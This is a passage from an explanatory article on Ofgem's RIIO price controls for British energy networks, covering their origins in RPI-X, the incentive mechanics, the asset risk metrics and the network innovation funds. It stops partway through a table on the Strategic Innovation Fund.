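# Ofgem's RIIO price controls and network innovation funds, and whether the model could pay for frontier AI safety work

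## Why Britain changed how it regulates energy networks

Since 2013, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, has used a method called RIIO ("Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs") to decide how much money the owners of the gas and electricity networks may collect from customers, and what they must deliver in return. RIIO replaced RPI-X, a simpler method that had been used since the networks were privatised. Ofgem argued that RPI-X suited a grid that changed slowly, but that climate policy would soon require faster change.

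### Monopolies that everyone pays for

Transmission networks carry electricity and gas across the country at high voltage or high pressure, and distribution networks carry them the last few miles to homes and workplaces. Both are natural monopolies, meaning that one supplier can serve an area more cheaply than two could. A rival electricity network would have to lay a second set of cables down the same streets, and customers there would end up paying for both. In *Electricity networks* (2020), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, gives this duplication as the reason each place has only one local network. Ofgem wrote in its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Impact Assessment* (2025) that the networks need price controls because they are natural monopolies.

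The government sold the electricity networks in 1990, after 43 years of state ownership. In 2020 three companies owned the transmission networks and six owned the 14 distribution networks, which now have five owners. Each network has its own territory and households cannot switch to another, so a network keeps its customers even if it is badly run or expensive.

Preventing abuse of that position is the job of Ofgem, the Office of Gas and Electricity Markets. It is a government department without a minister at its head, and its statutory purpose is to protect present and future energy consumers in England, Scotland and Wales. (Northern Ireland has its own regulator.)

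Households pay an energy supplier, which pays the network companies for carrying the energy. Generators pay network charges too. The National Audit Office put the typical household electricity bill in 2019 at £639 a year, of which £93 went on distribution and £37 on transmission. Across all customers, the electricity networks collected about £8bn a year. Nobody connected to the grid can decline these charges, so the public pays for whatever Ofgem adds to a network company's allowed revenue, whether for new cables or for research.

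### What a price control fixes

A price control sets in advance, usually for several years, how much revenue a monopoly network company may collect and what it must deliver. Fixing revenue in advance gives companies a reason to spend less, which they would mostly lack if Ofgem simply repaid their costs. Ofgem bases the revenue on its estimate of what an efficient company would need, and a company that spends less than the estimate keeps part of the saving. When the control ends, Ofgem makes a new estimate using what companies actually spent, so customers benefit from the lower costs from then on. Ofgem also sets performance targets so that companies don't cut costs by letting the service decline.

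To see how the main terms fit together, suppose a company has a regulatory asset value of £1,000m. This is Ofgem's running valuation of what investors have put into the network and not yet recovered, adjusted for inflation. It is an accounting figure that does not depend on the company's share price.

Investors earn an allowed return on that value. For 2026 to 2031, Ofgem has allowed National Grid's transmission business 6.12% a year above inflation on equity, assuming that debt finances 60% of the asset value, according to National Grid's *Ofgem's RIIO-T3 Final Determination published*. For the invented company, 6.12% on £400m of equity is about £24m a year. If lenders require 3% above inflation on the other £600m, that adds £18m, bringing the allowed return to about £42m.

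The company also has to run and extend its network. Ofgem gives it an allowance of £100m for the year for total expenditure, or totex, which counts repair crews and new substations in a single pot. Say that customers pay £40m of this at once and that the other £60m joins the asset value, for customers to repay over decades. Repayment of earlier investment (depreciation) comes to £25m this year. Leaving out tax, rewards and penalties, the company may collect:

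£40m of this year's spending + £25m depreciation + £42m return = £107m

The asset value grows by £60m and shrinks by £25m, ending the year at £1,035m before inflation, so next year's return will be a little larger. A surge in network investment therefore adds little to bills in its first year, but customers keep paying for it for a generation.

### RPI-X and its record

Under RPI-X, Ofgem let a company's charges rise each year by retail price inflation (the RPI) minus an efficiency factor, X. With inflation at 3% and X at 2%, charges could go up by 1%, a cut of roughly 2% in real terms. A company that found savings faster than X kept the difference until the next review, while a slower company bore the shortfall. Reviews normally took place every five years. Managers could decide for themselves how to run their networks, which was much of the formula's appeal.

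Ofgem's *RIIO* (2010), the factsheet that announced the replacement of RPI-X, credited the old method with a 50% reduction in network costs since 1990, £35bn of increased investment and significantly better reliability. Hannah Nixon, a partner at Ofgem who worked on the reform, put the fall in allowed revenues at up to 60% in *A new regulatory framework for energy networks?* (2010), an article for the journal of the economics consultancy Oxera.

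The National Audit Office found that the electricity networks' revenues fell in real terms between 1990 and 2001, then rose, and by 2020 were above their 1990 level. The system had also grown and become more reliable by then, and the networks still cost less per unit of generating capacity than in the early 1990s. RPI-X does seem to have cut costs a great deal, but revenues fell only in its first decade. By the time Ofgem reviewed the method, the companies had already made the easy savings, or at least customers had stopped seeing new savings in the total they paid.

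### The complaints behind RPI-X@20

Ofgem launched its review in March 2008 and called it RPI-X@20 because the method was nearly twenty years old. By July 2010 it had put proposals out for consultation in *Regulating energy networks for the future*, which also listed what people in and around the industry thought RPI-X had led to. The list records opinions rather than measurements, but most of the items are what one would predict from how RPI-X paid companies.

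One complaint was that network companies planned in five-year cycles. A cable lasts 30 or 40 years, but a company kept the gains from a cost saving only until the next price control reset. A project that cost money in year two and saved money from year eight onwards would not raise profits within that five-year control, however much it benefited customers.

People also complained that the companies paid attention to Ofgem instead of to their customers. This was sensible, since customers could not leave and Ofgem set the companies' revenue. In the Oxera article, Nixon called the companies "very much creatures of the regulatory regime" and concluded that the regime would have to change before the companies did.

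Ofgem also wrote that RPI-X had encouraged very little innovation beyond ideas that cut operating costs within the current control period. It did not reward ideas whose benefits came later or went to someone other than the network company. For example, a better control system might connect a wind farm sooner, which benefits the wind farm and the climate, but the network company might gain nothing. Ofgem had already set up two separate funds to address this problem, first the Innovation Funding Incentive and then the Low Carbon Networks Fund, a £500m scheme for electricity distributors covering 2010 to 2015.

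The consultation also reported that stakeholders thought companies were biased towards building things. For example, a company with an overloaded line might reinforce it rather than pay some customers to use less at peak times. The suspicion was at least reasonable, because new assets earn a return for decades and payments to customers do not. The last two criticisms were that companies had a limited appetite for risk and little interest in working with other parts of the energy industry.

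Decarbonisation made all of this urgent because it made the networks' future hard to predict. For most of the previous twenty years, as Nixon described it, planning a network had mainly meant forecasting growth in demand, and companies could be fairly confident that what they built would be used. Now the government wanted greenhouse gas emissions down 80% by 2050, and electricity generation was expected to be low-carbon by 2030. That meant wind farms in remote places, solar panels on houses, and perhaps electric cars and electric heating. An academic study for Ofgem set out five plausible electricity networks for 2050, including one that still relied mainly on large transmission lines and another in which customers managed much of their own supply through small local grids. The future of the gas network was even harder to predict, since by 2050 its pipes might be carrying carbon dioxide out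 to sea or be used much less.

Ofgem expected the networks to need £32bn of investment by 2020, at about double the rate of the previous two decades. The whole industry's regulatory asset value was £43bn, and networks made up around 18% of energy bills. Ofgem initially estimated that the new model might save £1bn compared with keeping RPI-X, or about 3% of the planned investment. That was a modest saving for a rewrite of the rules, and the larger hope was that companies would build the right things.

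### What the October 2010 decision changed and kept

Ofgem published its decision, also titled *Regulating energy networks for the future*, on 4 October 2010. It adopted all twelve July recommendations, with two small amendments on the inflation index and on how to check that companies could finance themselves.

Ofgem kept much of RPI-X. It would still fix revenue in advance, index it to retail prices, and allow a return on the regulatory asset value. Investors cared most about the return. Nixon had already said that there would be no retrospective action against investments made under the old rules, and that the existing arrangements let British networks raise money more cheaply than regulated networks in many other countries. Ofgem was about to seek £32bn of investment, so it had good reason to keep those arrangements.

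The main change under RIIO was that Ofgem would set outputs, defined results that a company must deliver, in six categories: safety, reliability, customer satisfaction, connection terms, environmental impact and social obligations. Ofgem described these outputs as a kind of contract between the companies and their customers. The companies would decide how to deliver them. Outputs would also help Ofgem tell whether a company had become more efficient or had merely done less, which was an old difficulty with cost-cutting incentives. Under the decision, a company that persistently failed to deliver could still face enforcement and ultimately lose its licence.

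Ofgem dropped the X from the RPI-X formula and would state allowed revenue in pounds. To counter the bias towards building, a single incentive rate would apply to all spending, so that a company gained as much from a pound saved on construction as from a pound saved on maintenance. Companies with good plans and good records could expect lighter scrutiny and an early settlement. Outside firms might win the right to deliver some large, separable projects. Time-limited innovation funding, modelled on the Low Carbon Networks Fund, would be available to all the gas and electricity networks.

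The most disputed change was the length of the control. Ofgem extended it from five years to eight, with a review of outputs halfway, to push companies to plan further ahead. Several network companies objected that this added risk for only a marginal effect on their planning. Respondents also feared that the halfway review would become a full one, which would in practice have made the control four years long, shorter than the old five. Ofgem replied that careful drafting and rules for adjusting revenue during the period could deal with this, and kept the right to return to five-year controls later. It did not dwell on the opposite risk, that a settlement too generous to the companies would last for eight years.

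### The controls since 2013

Ofgem applied RIIO to each sector when that sector's existing price control ended. Electricity distribution's control ran until 2015, so it joined two years after the others and has been on a different schedule ever since.

| Round | Electricity transmission, gas transmission and gas distribution | Electricity distribution |
|---|---|---|
| RIIO-1 | 1 April 2013 to 31 March 2021 | 1 April 2015 to 31 March 2023 |
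| RIIO-2 | 1 April 2021 to 31 March 2026 | 1 April 2023 to 31 March 2028 |
| RIIO-3 | 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2031 | 1 April 2028 to 31 March 2033 |

The eight-year control lasted for one round. From RIIO-2 onwards every period is five years again.

RIIO-3 is already running for three of the four sectors. In its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), Ofgem initially approved £28.7bn of spending: £14.8bn for gas distribution, £10.7bn for electricity transmission and £3.2bn for gas transmission. The total could reach about £90bn by 2031. Most of the increase would go on electricity transmission projects that Ofgem will approve as the need for them becomes clear. If all of them go ahead, Ofgem expects network charges for a household with median energy use to be around £108 higher by 2031. It also expects the investment to save such a household £80 compared with doing nothing,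 largely because Britain would pay less to generators whose power the grid cannot carry.

The third round for electricity distribution is called ED3. Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Consultation* (2025) set its dates, and Ofgem published the rules on 21 May 2026. It asked the five companies to submit business plans in December 2026, and intends to publish draft decisions in summer 2027 and final ones by the end of that year (Ofgem, 2026). National Grid has already submitted a plan to invest up to £12bn over the five years, according to *National Grid $15.6bn plan to Ofgem for UK electricity upgrade* (Mishra, 2026).

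## The economic design: how outputs and costs set a company's revenue

A network company knows far more about its own cables and costs than Ofgem does. Ofgem can see what a company spent last year, but not what a well-run company would have spent. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another to do a job and the party doing the job knows more about it. *RIIO Economics* (Jenkins, 2011) described RIIO as an attempt to deal with this by leaving decisions to the companies and arranging payments so that the most profitable decision is also good for customers. Jenkins had run the review at Ofgem and warned that the paper was not an independent assessment, so it is best read as a statement of what the designers intended.

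RIIO is meant to imitate a competitive market, where a firm that finds a cheaper or better way to serve its customers earns unusually high profits until rivals catch up and prices fall. Energy networks have no rivals to push prices down, so Ofgem resets their revenues when a price control ends.

### Outputs

Within the six output categories, Ofgem sets primary outputs, which are specific results that customers care about. For reliability in electricity distribution, these are the number of customers who lose power and the minutes they go without it. Ofgem's *Handbook for implementing the RIIO model* (2010) lists tests for choosing primary outputs, including whether the company has enough control over the result and whether Ofgem can measure it and compare it between companies. Ofgem intended to attach less money to outputs that failed some of the tests. Large rewards for a badly measured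 output would encourage companies to improve the measured figure and neglect the service.

The scheme for power cuts in RIIO-ED1, the electricity distribution part of RIIO-1, shows how much work it can take to define a single output. According to Ofgem's *Guide to the RIIO-ED1 electricity distribution price control* (2017), each network had targets for unplanned cuts based on its own history and other networks' performance. The targets tightened every year. Planned cuts counted at half the rate, because customers who have had notice suffer less. Ofgem left out severe storms, defined as bad weather that caused more than eight times the average daily number of faults within 24 hours. A company could also ask to exclude a one-off event outside its control, but had to show that it had taken reasonable precautions. Without these exclusions, shareholders' returns would depend heavily on the weather.

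Ofgem capped the yearly reward and penalty. It set the caps on its incentives by calculating how much each could change shareholders' returns, so that no single output would dominate the others.

Some outputs had no financial reward or penalty. Safety had none because the Health and Safety Executive already enforces safety law, and Ofgem did not want to duplicate its work. For the companies' own carbon footprints, Ofgem published a league table. A company could lose up to 0.9% of base revenue a year over its dealings with large customers who wanted a connection, but it could not earn a reward. Ofgem reasoned that a firm in a competitive market gets no bonus for responding to its customers but loses them if it doesn't.

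Financial rewards matter most where the benefit goes to someone else. If a company spends £1m on cutting emissions, its customers pay but everybody gains, so a company that counts only its own costs and revenues will do too little. A reward for the wider benefit can correct this. Jenkins thought this feasible but difficult, because there was no credible carbon price for calculating the right reward.

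### Business plans and fast-tracking

Each company writes a business plan that sets out what it will deliver, what that will cost and which alternatives it considered. Under RPI-X, the regulator largely had to show that a company's costs were too high. Under RIIO, the regulator asks the company to show that its costs are efficient, which makes sense because the company holds the cost information.

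A company has little reason to write an honest, lean plan if the only result is a smaller allowance. Ofgem therefore offered fast-tracking, which meant it would accept an outstanding plan as submitted and settle that company's price control early. All the electricity distributors submitted plans in July 2013, but only Western Power Distribution, which owned four of the 14 networks, was fast-tracked. It received an upfront payment of 2.5% of totex, a sharing factor of 70%, and a guarantee that it would not end up worse off than the companies that settled later. Its licence was also finished about eight months before theirs.

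Ofgem told the owners of the other ten networks which parts of their plans looked inefficient, and they submitted revised plans in March 2014. Fast-tracking thus made companies compete at the planning stage, although they never compete for customers. Ofgem had created the fast-track reward because it found it hard to tell whether a plan's costs were inflated, but it still had to make that judgment to decide which plans to fast-track.

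### The totex allowance

For the companies it did not fast-track, Ofgem estimated efficient costs itself. It compared the companies' total costs statistically, compared particular types of cost, and had individual schemes assessed on their merits. It set the benchmark at the upper quartile, roughly the level that the most efficient quarter of companies achieved. A company can look cheap through luck or bad data, so Ofgem did not use the best performer as the benchmark.

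Ofgem set the final allowance by weighting its own estimate at 75% and the company's forecast at 25%. If Ofgem thought a job should cost £1,000m and the company forecast £1,100m, the allowance was £1,025m. Ofgem said it gave the company's forecast some weight because its own information was imperfect.

Treating all spending as a single pot was meant to remove the bias towards building. Take a company with an overloaded line, which can install a transformer for £10m or pay some customers £8m to use less power at peak times. Under RIIO a fixed share of totex joins the regulatory asset value whatever the company buys. At 60%, that is £6m for the transformer and £4.8m for the payments. The company also keeps part of the £2m it saves by choosing the payments, so the cheaper option should win. (This relies on the allowed return being about what investors actually require. If it is much higher,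 a bigger asset value is worth having for its own sake.)

### Sharing factor and return on regulatory equity

The sharing factor sets how investors and customers split the savings when a company spends less than its allowance. At 60%, investors keep £60 of each £100 saved, before tax, and customers get the other £40 through lower charges. The same split applies to overspending, so investors bear £60 of each extra £100.

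Ofgem fixed the factor for the whole price control and applied it equally to every year, so a pound of underspending is worth the same to a company in any year. In the early days of RPI-X, by contrast, a company kept a saving for nearly five years if it found it just after a review, but kept almost nothing if it found it just before the next one. Managers therefore had a reason to delay savings until after the next review.

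To compare companies, Ofgem uses the return on regulatory equity, which adds gains and losses from incentives to the base return.

**Illustration (invented figures).** A company has notional equity of £700m. "Notional" means that Ofgem assumes a standard mix of debt and equity, so the company's actual borrowing does not affect the figure. The base return is 7%, the sharing factor is 50%, and the company underspends its allowance by £10m a year. It also earns a £3m reward for beating its output targets. Leaving out tax:

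| | £m a year | Return on £700m of equity |
|---|---|---|
| Base return | 49 | 7.0% |
| Company's half of the £10m underspend | 5 | 0.7% |
| Output reward | 3 | 0.4% |
| Total | 57 | 8.1% |

If the company had overspent by £10m and paid a £3m penalty, its return would have been about 5.9%. This matches the theory's prediction that good companies earn more than the base return and bad ones earn less.

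The £5m would be the same, though, if the company had found no savings and Ofgem had set the allowance £10m too high. Customers would then pay £10m too much and get half of it back. A higher sharing factor makes managers try harder to cut costs, but it also makes Ofgem's mistakes more expensive. Oxera (2021) reported that Ofgem chose a range of 15% to 50% for electricity distribution's second RIIO control. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Final Determinations Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledged a risk that companies would find fewer savings because of its new tools.

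The sharing factor also affects how large output rewards should be. Suppose that preventing some power cuts is worth £1m to customers. With a 50% sharing factor, the company bears only half of what it spends on preventing them, so a £1m reward would make it worth spending almost £2m, far more than the benefit to customers. A £500,000 reward would make it worth spending up to £1m, which matches the benefit. Ofgem therefore included the sharing factor when it calculated the rewards for reducing power cuts.

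### The information quality incentive

A company's forecast counts for a quarter of its allowance, so it can raise the allowance by overstating its expected costs. If it expects to spend £100m but forecasts £130m, the allowance rises by £7.5m, and the company keeps a share of that as apparent savings. The information quality incentive was supposed to make this unprofitable.

It can be worked out with a little calculus. Measure all costs as a percentage of Ofgem's own estimate, so that a forecast of 100 agrees with Ofgem. The company forecasts b and truly expects to spend c. The forecast determines its allowance A(b), its sharing factor s(b) and an upfront payment I(b), which is negative if the company has to pay. Its profit is:

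profit = I(b) + s(b) × (A(b) − c)

The company cannot change c by writing a different number in its plan, so it picks the b that makes profit largest. When b rises slightly, profit changes at the rate:

I′(b) + s′(b) × (A(b) − c) + s(b) × A′(b)

For an honest forecast to be the best choice, this has to equal zero at b = c, whatever c is. Ofgem therefore needs an upfront payment that satisfies:

I′(b) = −s′(b) × (A(b) − b) − s(b) × A′(b)

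With that payment in place, the rate of change in profit simplifies to s′(b) × (b − c). Ofgem lowers the sharing factor as the forecast rises, so s′(b) is negative. Profit therefore rises with b while b is below c, peaks at b = c, and falls once b is above c. If every company had the same sharing factor, s′(b) would be zero and profit would be the same for every forecast, so companies would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

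The logic also holds for a company that is unsure of its costs. Profit is linear in c, so a company that cares only about its expected profit does best by forecasting its expected cost.

Ofgem's real numbers for electricity distribution fit this condition. They appear in the CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015), the Competition and Markets Authority's ruling on an appeal by an energy supplier. The allowances in Ofgem's matrix follow A(b) = 75 + 0.25b, and the sharing factors follow s(b) = 1.10 − 0.005b. Put into the condition above, these give I′(b) = 0.1 − 0.0025b, and so:

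I(b) = K + 0.1b − 0.00125b²

K is a constant that Ofgem can choose. With K at about 4.2, the formula reproduces every upfront payment in the matrix to one decimal place. These are five of the nine columns, turned into rows, with the company's profit for three levels of true cost:

| Forecast | Sharing factor | Allowance | Upfront payment | Profit if true cost is 100 | Profit if true cost is 110 | Profit if true cost is 120 |
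|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 65% | 97.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 | −5.1 | −11.6 |
| 100 | 60% | 100.0 | 1.7 | **1.7** | −4.3 | −10.3 |
| 110 | 55% | 102.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | **−4.1** | −9.6 |
| 120 | 50% | 105.0 | −1.8 | 0.7 | −4.3 | **−9.3** |
| 130 | 45% | 107.5 | −3.9 | −0.6 | −5.1 | −9.6 |

In each column, profit is highest on the row where the forecast equals the true cost. A company whose true cost is 100 loses 0.6 if it forecasts 130. Without the upfront payment, it would have earned 3.4.

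On paper, the mechanism works as intended, but the incentive is weak. Under the formulas, a wrong forecast costs the company 0.0025 × (b − c)² compared with an honest one. Exaggerating by 10 points costs 0.25% of the benchmark, or £2.5m on a £1bn benchmark for the whole eight years. A company with any other reason to forecast high could easily decide that this was worth paying.

Companies did have reasons to exaggerate their forecasts. The derivation treats Ofgem's estimate as fixed, but Ofgem used the companies' forecasts in its benchmarking. With only six company groups, one that exaggerated could hope to raise the benchmark a little. The derivation also covers a single price control, while a real company expects another and may not want to reveal how cheaply it can operate. Jenkins, who supported keeping the incentive, wrote that it might still be unclear whether it worked and called it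 "most famous for its complexity".

The five groups that Ofgem did not fast-track ended up with forecasts 3.8% to 13.4% above its estimate and sharing factors of 53% to 58%.

The constant K doesn't affect which forecast is best, but it matters a lot to customers because it raises or lowers every company's payment together. Ofgem had planned for a company at 100 to break even, which requires a K of 2.5. After seeing the business plans, it moved the break-even point to 102.9, which raised K to 4.2. The five groups' benchmarks totalled about £16.8bn, so the 1.7-point increase in K was worth roughly £290m, the same as Ofgem's own figure for the extra cost to consumers. The appeal challenged this change because it could hardly improve forecasts already submitted. The CMA partly agreed and cut the companies' revenue by around £105m, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*.

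### Uncertainty mechanisms

Some costs depend on events that a company cannot control or foresee. If Ofgem fixed an allowance for them, the company would make a windfall profit or loss, and investors would want a higher return for taking the risk. Ofgem instead uses uncertainty mechanisms to adjust the allowance.

The simplest adjustments are automatic. Ofgem updated revenues every year for retail price inflation and for market interest rates on debt. Until the end of 2019, it let distributors pass the fixed charge for using smart meter data on to customers. After that, distributors had to pay the charge out of the savings they made from the data. Other mechanisms adjust revenue by formula when the volume of work changes.

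A re-opener is a fresh decision during the price control. Either Ofgem or a company could ask for one if spending to meet demand was 20% above or below the settlement, which might happen if people bought electric cars much faster or slower than expected.

Re-openers also helped when nobody yet knew what work was needed. UK Power Networks, which serves London and the south-east, asked for money to inspect and replace link boxes, the underground switching points on its network, after a few exploded beneath pavements. Ofgem accepted that the danger was real but did not think the evidence could support an eight-year budget, so it gave the company a two-year allowance and scheduled a re-opener for 2017.

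Each mechanism has a drawback. A company that can pass a cost on has little reason to reduce it, and one that can ask for more money will put effort into asking. Jenkins wrote that Ofgem should keep the mechanisms to a minimum for this reason. Companies need more protection from bad luck when the efficiency incentive is stronger, but that protection weakens the incentive.

### The case for eight years

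According to Jenkins, five-year planning discourages investments such as a technology for managing local power flows that costs a lot for four years and then provides better service at lower cost for forty. Frequent reviews also discourage savings, because when a company shows that it can operate more cheaply, the regulator gives it a smaller allowance next time. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

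A longer price control makes more projects worthwhile in its early years but does little for those that start later. Suppose a project costs £10m upfront and saves £2m a year, starting immediately, and the sharing factor is 50%. The company bears £5m of the cost and keeps £1m of the savings each year until Ofgem resets the allowance. Ignoring interest, the company breaks even if it starts the project in the first year of a five-year control, and gains £3m if it starts in the first year of an eight-year control. If it starts in year five of the eight-year control, it gets only four years of savings and loses £1m.

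Jenkins expected the extension to shift companies' attention to the long term, "at least at the margin". This change would not remove every problem caused by a known review date, so the designers also made some parts of RIIO independent of that date. The asset value lasts through many price controls, and Ofgem promised not to reduce it retrospectively as long as companies delivered their outputs. Ofgem could also allow companies money in one control for work whose benefits would come in a later one. It acknowledged in its handbook that the choice of eight years was partly a matter of judgement.

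### Paying for lower asset risk

A company can look efficient by no longer replacing old equipment. It spends less and keeps its share of the savings, and power cuts may not increase for years. By the time the equipment starts to fail, shareholders have already received the gains and customers face a large repair bill. Longer price controls make this more tempting. Ofgem therefore needed a way to check, before anything went wrong, whether a company was looking after its network.

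RIIO-1 did this with what Ofgem called secondary deliverables. For each important asset, a company estimated its health, based on age, condition and history of faults, and its criticality, meaning the financial consequences if it failed. Together these gave a figure in pounds, called monetised risk. Companies forecast the total risk on their networks with and without the planned investment, and Ofgem set the difference as a target. A company could do more work on transformers and less on cables than it had planned, provided it achieved the total reduction.

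At the end of the control, a company that fell short without a good reason would lose the money it had avoided spending and pay a penalty of 2.5% of the value of the shortfall. A company that could justify doing more than its target would recover the extra cost, plus a 2.5% reward.

For RIIO-2 Ofgem developed this into the Network Asset Risk Metric. Ofgem's *NARM Handbook* (2025) gives the basic formula:

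risk of asset failure = probability of failure × consequence of failure

The consequences fall into four groups: lost supply, injuries and deaths, environmental damage, and the company's own repair costs. For consequences with no market price, such as deaths, the methods use standard government valuations where possible. The results are in "risk pounds" (R£) to distinguish them from actual money.

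For example, an old transformer with a 2% chance of failing this year, and consequences of £5m if it does, has a risk of R£100,000. Replacing it with a new one that has a 0.1% chance of failing cuts the risk to R£5,000, a benefit of R£95,000 this year. The benefit grows over time because the old transformer would have kept deteriorating. RIIO-1 counted risk in a single year, which could make a patch that lasts five years look as good as a replacement that lasts forty. For transmission companies, the newer metric adds up the benefits over the asset's expected life. Gas distribution kept the single-year measure in RIIO-2.

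Ofgem then works out how much it is paying for each unit of risk reduction. If it allows a company £60m for a long-term reduction of R£300m, it is paying 20p for each risk pound. If the company delivers only R£270m and cannot justify the shortfall, Ofgem takes back 20p × 30m = £6m and adds a penalty of 2.5% of that, which is £150,000. Small deviations, within a band that Ofgem sets, need no justification. Ofgem pays nothing for extra risk reduction that a company cannot justify.

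Taking back the £6m deters under-delivery much more than the penalty, which is tiny. But the deterrent is imperfect because the £6m is based on an average cost of 20p per risk pound. A company that skipped jobs costing 40p per risk pound would avoid spending £12m and lose only £6m. To address this, Ofgem values a shortfall separately when it can trace the shortfall to a particular project. It also splits electricity transmission into seven asset types and gas transmission into three cost bands, and assesses each one on its own.

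A company can also reduce its measured risk without doing any work on its network, for instance by correcting records that understated the condition of some assets. Ofgem adjusts the target for changes like this, and for equipment that wears out faster or slower than forecast. If the method for measuring risk changes, Ofgem recalculates the target so that it is equally hard to meet. These adjustments take a lot of administration, much of which depends on data that the companies collect about themselves.

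The transmission and gas distribution companies had to report their RIIO-2 results by 31 October 2026, and Ofgem will adjust their revenue during RIIO-3. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Regulatory Instructions and Guidance (RIGs) for Network Asset Risk Metric (NARM)* (2026) confirms that it has kept the metric for the new controls. Electricity distributors still use separate health, criticality and risk indices, which will become part of the metric in their next control, according to the Energy Networks Association's *CNAIM v3.0 methodology changes explained* (2026).

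### What has to be true for this to work

Everything above assumes that Ofgem can measure what it pays for, which it could not do accurately for electricity lost in the wires. Distributors do not pay for this electricity, so they have no reason of their own to save it, and Ofgem used to reward them for reducing losses against a target. It had to remove the scheme because of problems with the data. In RIIO-1 it replaced the target with a licence duty to keep losses as low as reasonably practicable, along with published strategies, annual reports and a discretionary reward of up to £32m in total. Ofgem was then judging what companies said they were doing about losses, which is much weaker than paying for results.

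The asset risk metric is also hard to measure, because no one can observe a probability of failure directly. Engineers estimate it from the asset's age and condition and from how similar assets have performed. Reckon (2025) starts from the same kind of evidence in a paper on creating a similar metric for water companies. This method is reasonable for transformers, which exist in large numbers and have a century-long history of failures, but it would be much less so for equipment without such a history.

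Ofgem also needs a usable estimate of costs. It could compare 14 electricity distribution networks, but Britain has only one gas transmission company. With perfect information, Ofgem would set targets that an efficient company could meet but not beat. Because its information is incomplete, investors may expect to earn more than the allowed return, a difference that Frontier Economics' *Incentive implications of Ofgem's outperformance wedge* calls an "informational wedge". Companies and Ofgem still disagree widely about costs. According to Oxera (2025), Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline totex that companies requested in RIIO-3, compared with 84% in RIIO-2. These percentages don't show whether companies padded their plans or Ofgem cut necessary work.

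Finally, companies have to believe that Ofgem will keep its promises. A manager who expects the regulator to confiscate large profits will not work hard to earn them, and one who expects a rescue will not worry much about losses. Jenkins thought that legal powers and detailed rules could help, but that Ofgem would mostly have to earn credibility by keeping its commitments over several price controls. That means letting companies keep high returns that come from good work. This is hard when customers are paying and Ofgem often cannot tell whether the returns came from good work or from its own generous estimates.

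## The innovation funds: who pays, who competes and what is paid for

Ofgem did not expect price controls alone to produce enough innovation, so since before RIIO began it has made customers pay for separate innovation funds. *An Independent Evaluation of the LCNF* (2016), which Ofgem commissioned from the consultancy Pöyry, reports that regulated companies argued that the regulator might not let them recover the cost of a failed project, and that the next price review would give customers some or all of the savings from a successful one.

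Suppose a company spends £4m on a three-year trial that has a one-in-four chance of working. If it works, it saves £3m a year for twenty years. Ignoring interest, the expected saving is £15m, so the trial is well worth running. But under a five-year price control with a 50% sharing factor, the company bears £2m of the cost and, if the trial works, keeps £1.5m a year for the two years left before the next review. Its expected share of the savings is £0.75m, so it loses £1.25m on average by running the trial.

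If customers pay 90% of the cost and the company 10%, the company puts in £400,000 and expects a net gain of £350,000. Customers carry most of the loss if the trial fails, which is reasonable because they get most of the benefit if it works. Other networks can copy a successful trial, which helps their customers but earns nothing for the company that ran it.

Ofgem meant the funding to be temporary, and expected RIIO's incentives to eventually make innovation part of companies' normal business. Customers are still paying for the funds in 2026, and Ofgem has committed them to keep paying until 2031.

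### The Low Carbon Networks Fund

Of the £500m in the Low Carbon Networks Fund, up to £320m was for large "Tier 2" projects and £100m was for rewards, which left about £80m for small "Tier 1" projects. Tier 1 paid part of a project's cost. For Tier 2, companies bid in an annual competition, and Ofgem chose a few flagship projects.

Pöyry counted 42 Tier 1 and 23 Tier 2 projects. Ofgem approved about £250m for them, not counting what the companies and their partners contributed. That was well short of the £400m available for projects, so the size of the fund does not seem to have limited the amount of innovation.

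The rewards were for delivery, which Ofgem judged by whether a company had kept to its timetable, met the project's delivery criteria and handled changes well. A project could earn a reward even if the expected benefits never appeared, as long as the company had learned something valuable and shared it. Companies had to apply, and Ofgem assessed each application separately, as in its *Decision on 2016 Low Carbon Networks Fund Successful Delivery Reward applications*.

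Paying for delivery makes sense for research, because a well-run trial that fails can save other companies from repeating it. It is also much easier to check whether a company did what it promised than whether the result was useful. But a company that knows it will be judged against its own plan has a reason to promise only what it is sure it can do.

### The RIIO-1 package

RIIO-1 replaced the fund with three schemes and extended them to gas and to electricity transmission.

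The largest was the Network Innovation Competition, an annual contest with separate funding for gas and electricity. It paid part of the cost of projects at almost any stage, from research to pilot schemes, and excluded only work on basic scientific principles. Technology firms and other outsiders could take part if they partnered with a network company.

Ofgem set the electricity pot at £30m a year in 2013. It raised this to £90m a year for the first two years after the distributors joined RIIO in April 2015. In 2016 it proposed cutting the pot to £70m a year, saying companies should deliver more innovation for less money. It proposed this even though Pöyry had estimated that the earlier fund's benefits would exceed its costs. Ofgem also said it would explore with the government whether to change the law so that outsiders could bid directly.

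The Network Innovation Allowance paid for smaller projects. Each company had a capped sum to spend, so it did not have to compete for funding for each project. It lost any money it did not spend.

The third scheme, the Innovation Roll-out Mechanism, paid for putting proven ideas into everyday use. Ofgem had fixed allowances for eight years, so without the scheme, a company that proved a new technology in year three might have had no budget to install it until the next price control.

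The allowance survived into RIIO-2, while the Strategic Innovation Fund replaced the competition.

| Fund | Period | Money available | How companies get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Carbon Networks Fund | 2010 to 2015 | Up to £500m | Part-funding for small projects, annual contest for large ones, rewards for delivery |
| Network Innovation Competition (electricity) | From 2013 | £30m a year, then £90m from 2015 | Annual contest |
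| Strategic Innovation Fund, RIIO-2 | From 2021 | £450m | Staged contest |
| Network Innovation Allowance, RIIO-2 | From 2021 | About £278m | Capped sum for each company |
| Strategic Innovation Fund, RIIO-3 | 2026 to 2031 | About £500m | Staged contest |
| Network Innovation Allowance, RIIO-3 | 2026 to 2031 | £258.5m | Capped sum for each company |

The RIIO-2 figures come from Innovate UK Business Connect's *Ofgem Strategic Innovation Fund* and the Energy Networks Association's *Energy Innovation Summit*. The last row leaves out the electricity distributors, whose RIIO-2 control runs until 2028. Ofgem gave them a three-year allowance, then extended it to the final two years for most of them, according to its *Decision on Network Innovation Allowance RIIO-2 Governance V4 Update* (2026).

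### How the Strategic Innovation Fund works

The fund pays for projects in stages. Ofgem's *SIF Governance Document* (2026) gives these typical limits:

| Stage | Work | Length | Money from the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
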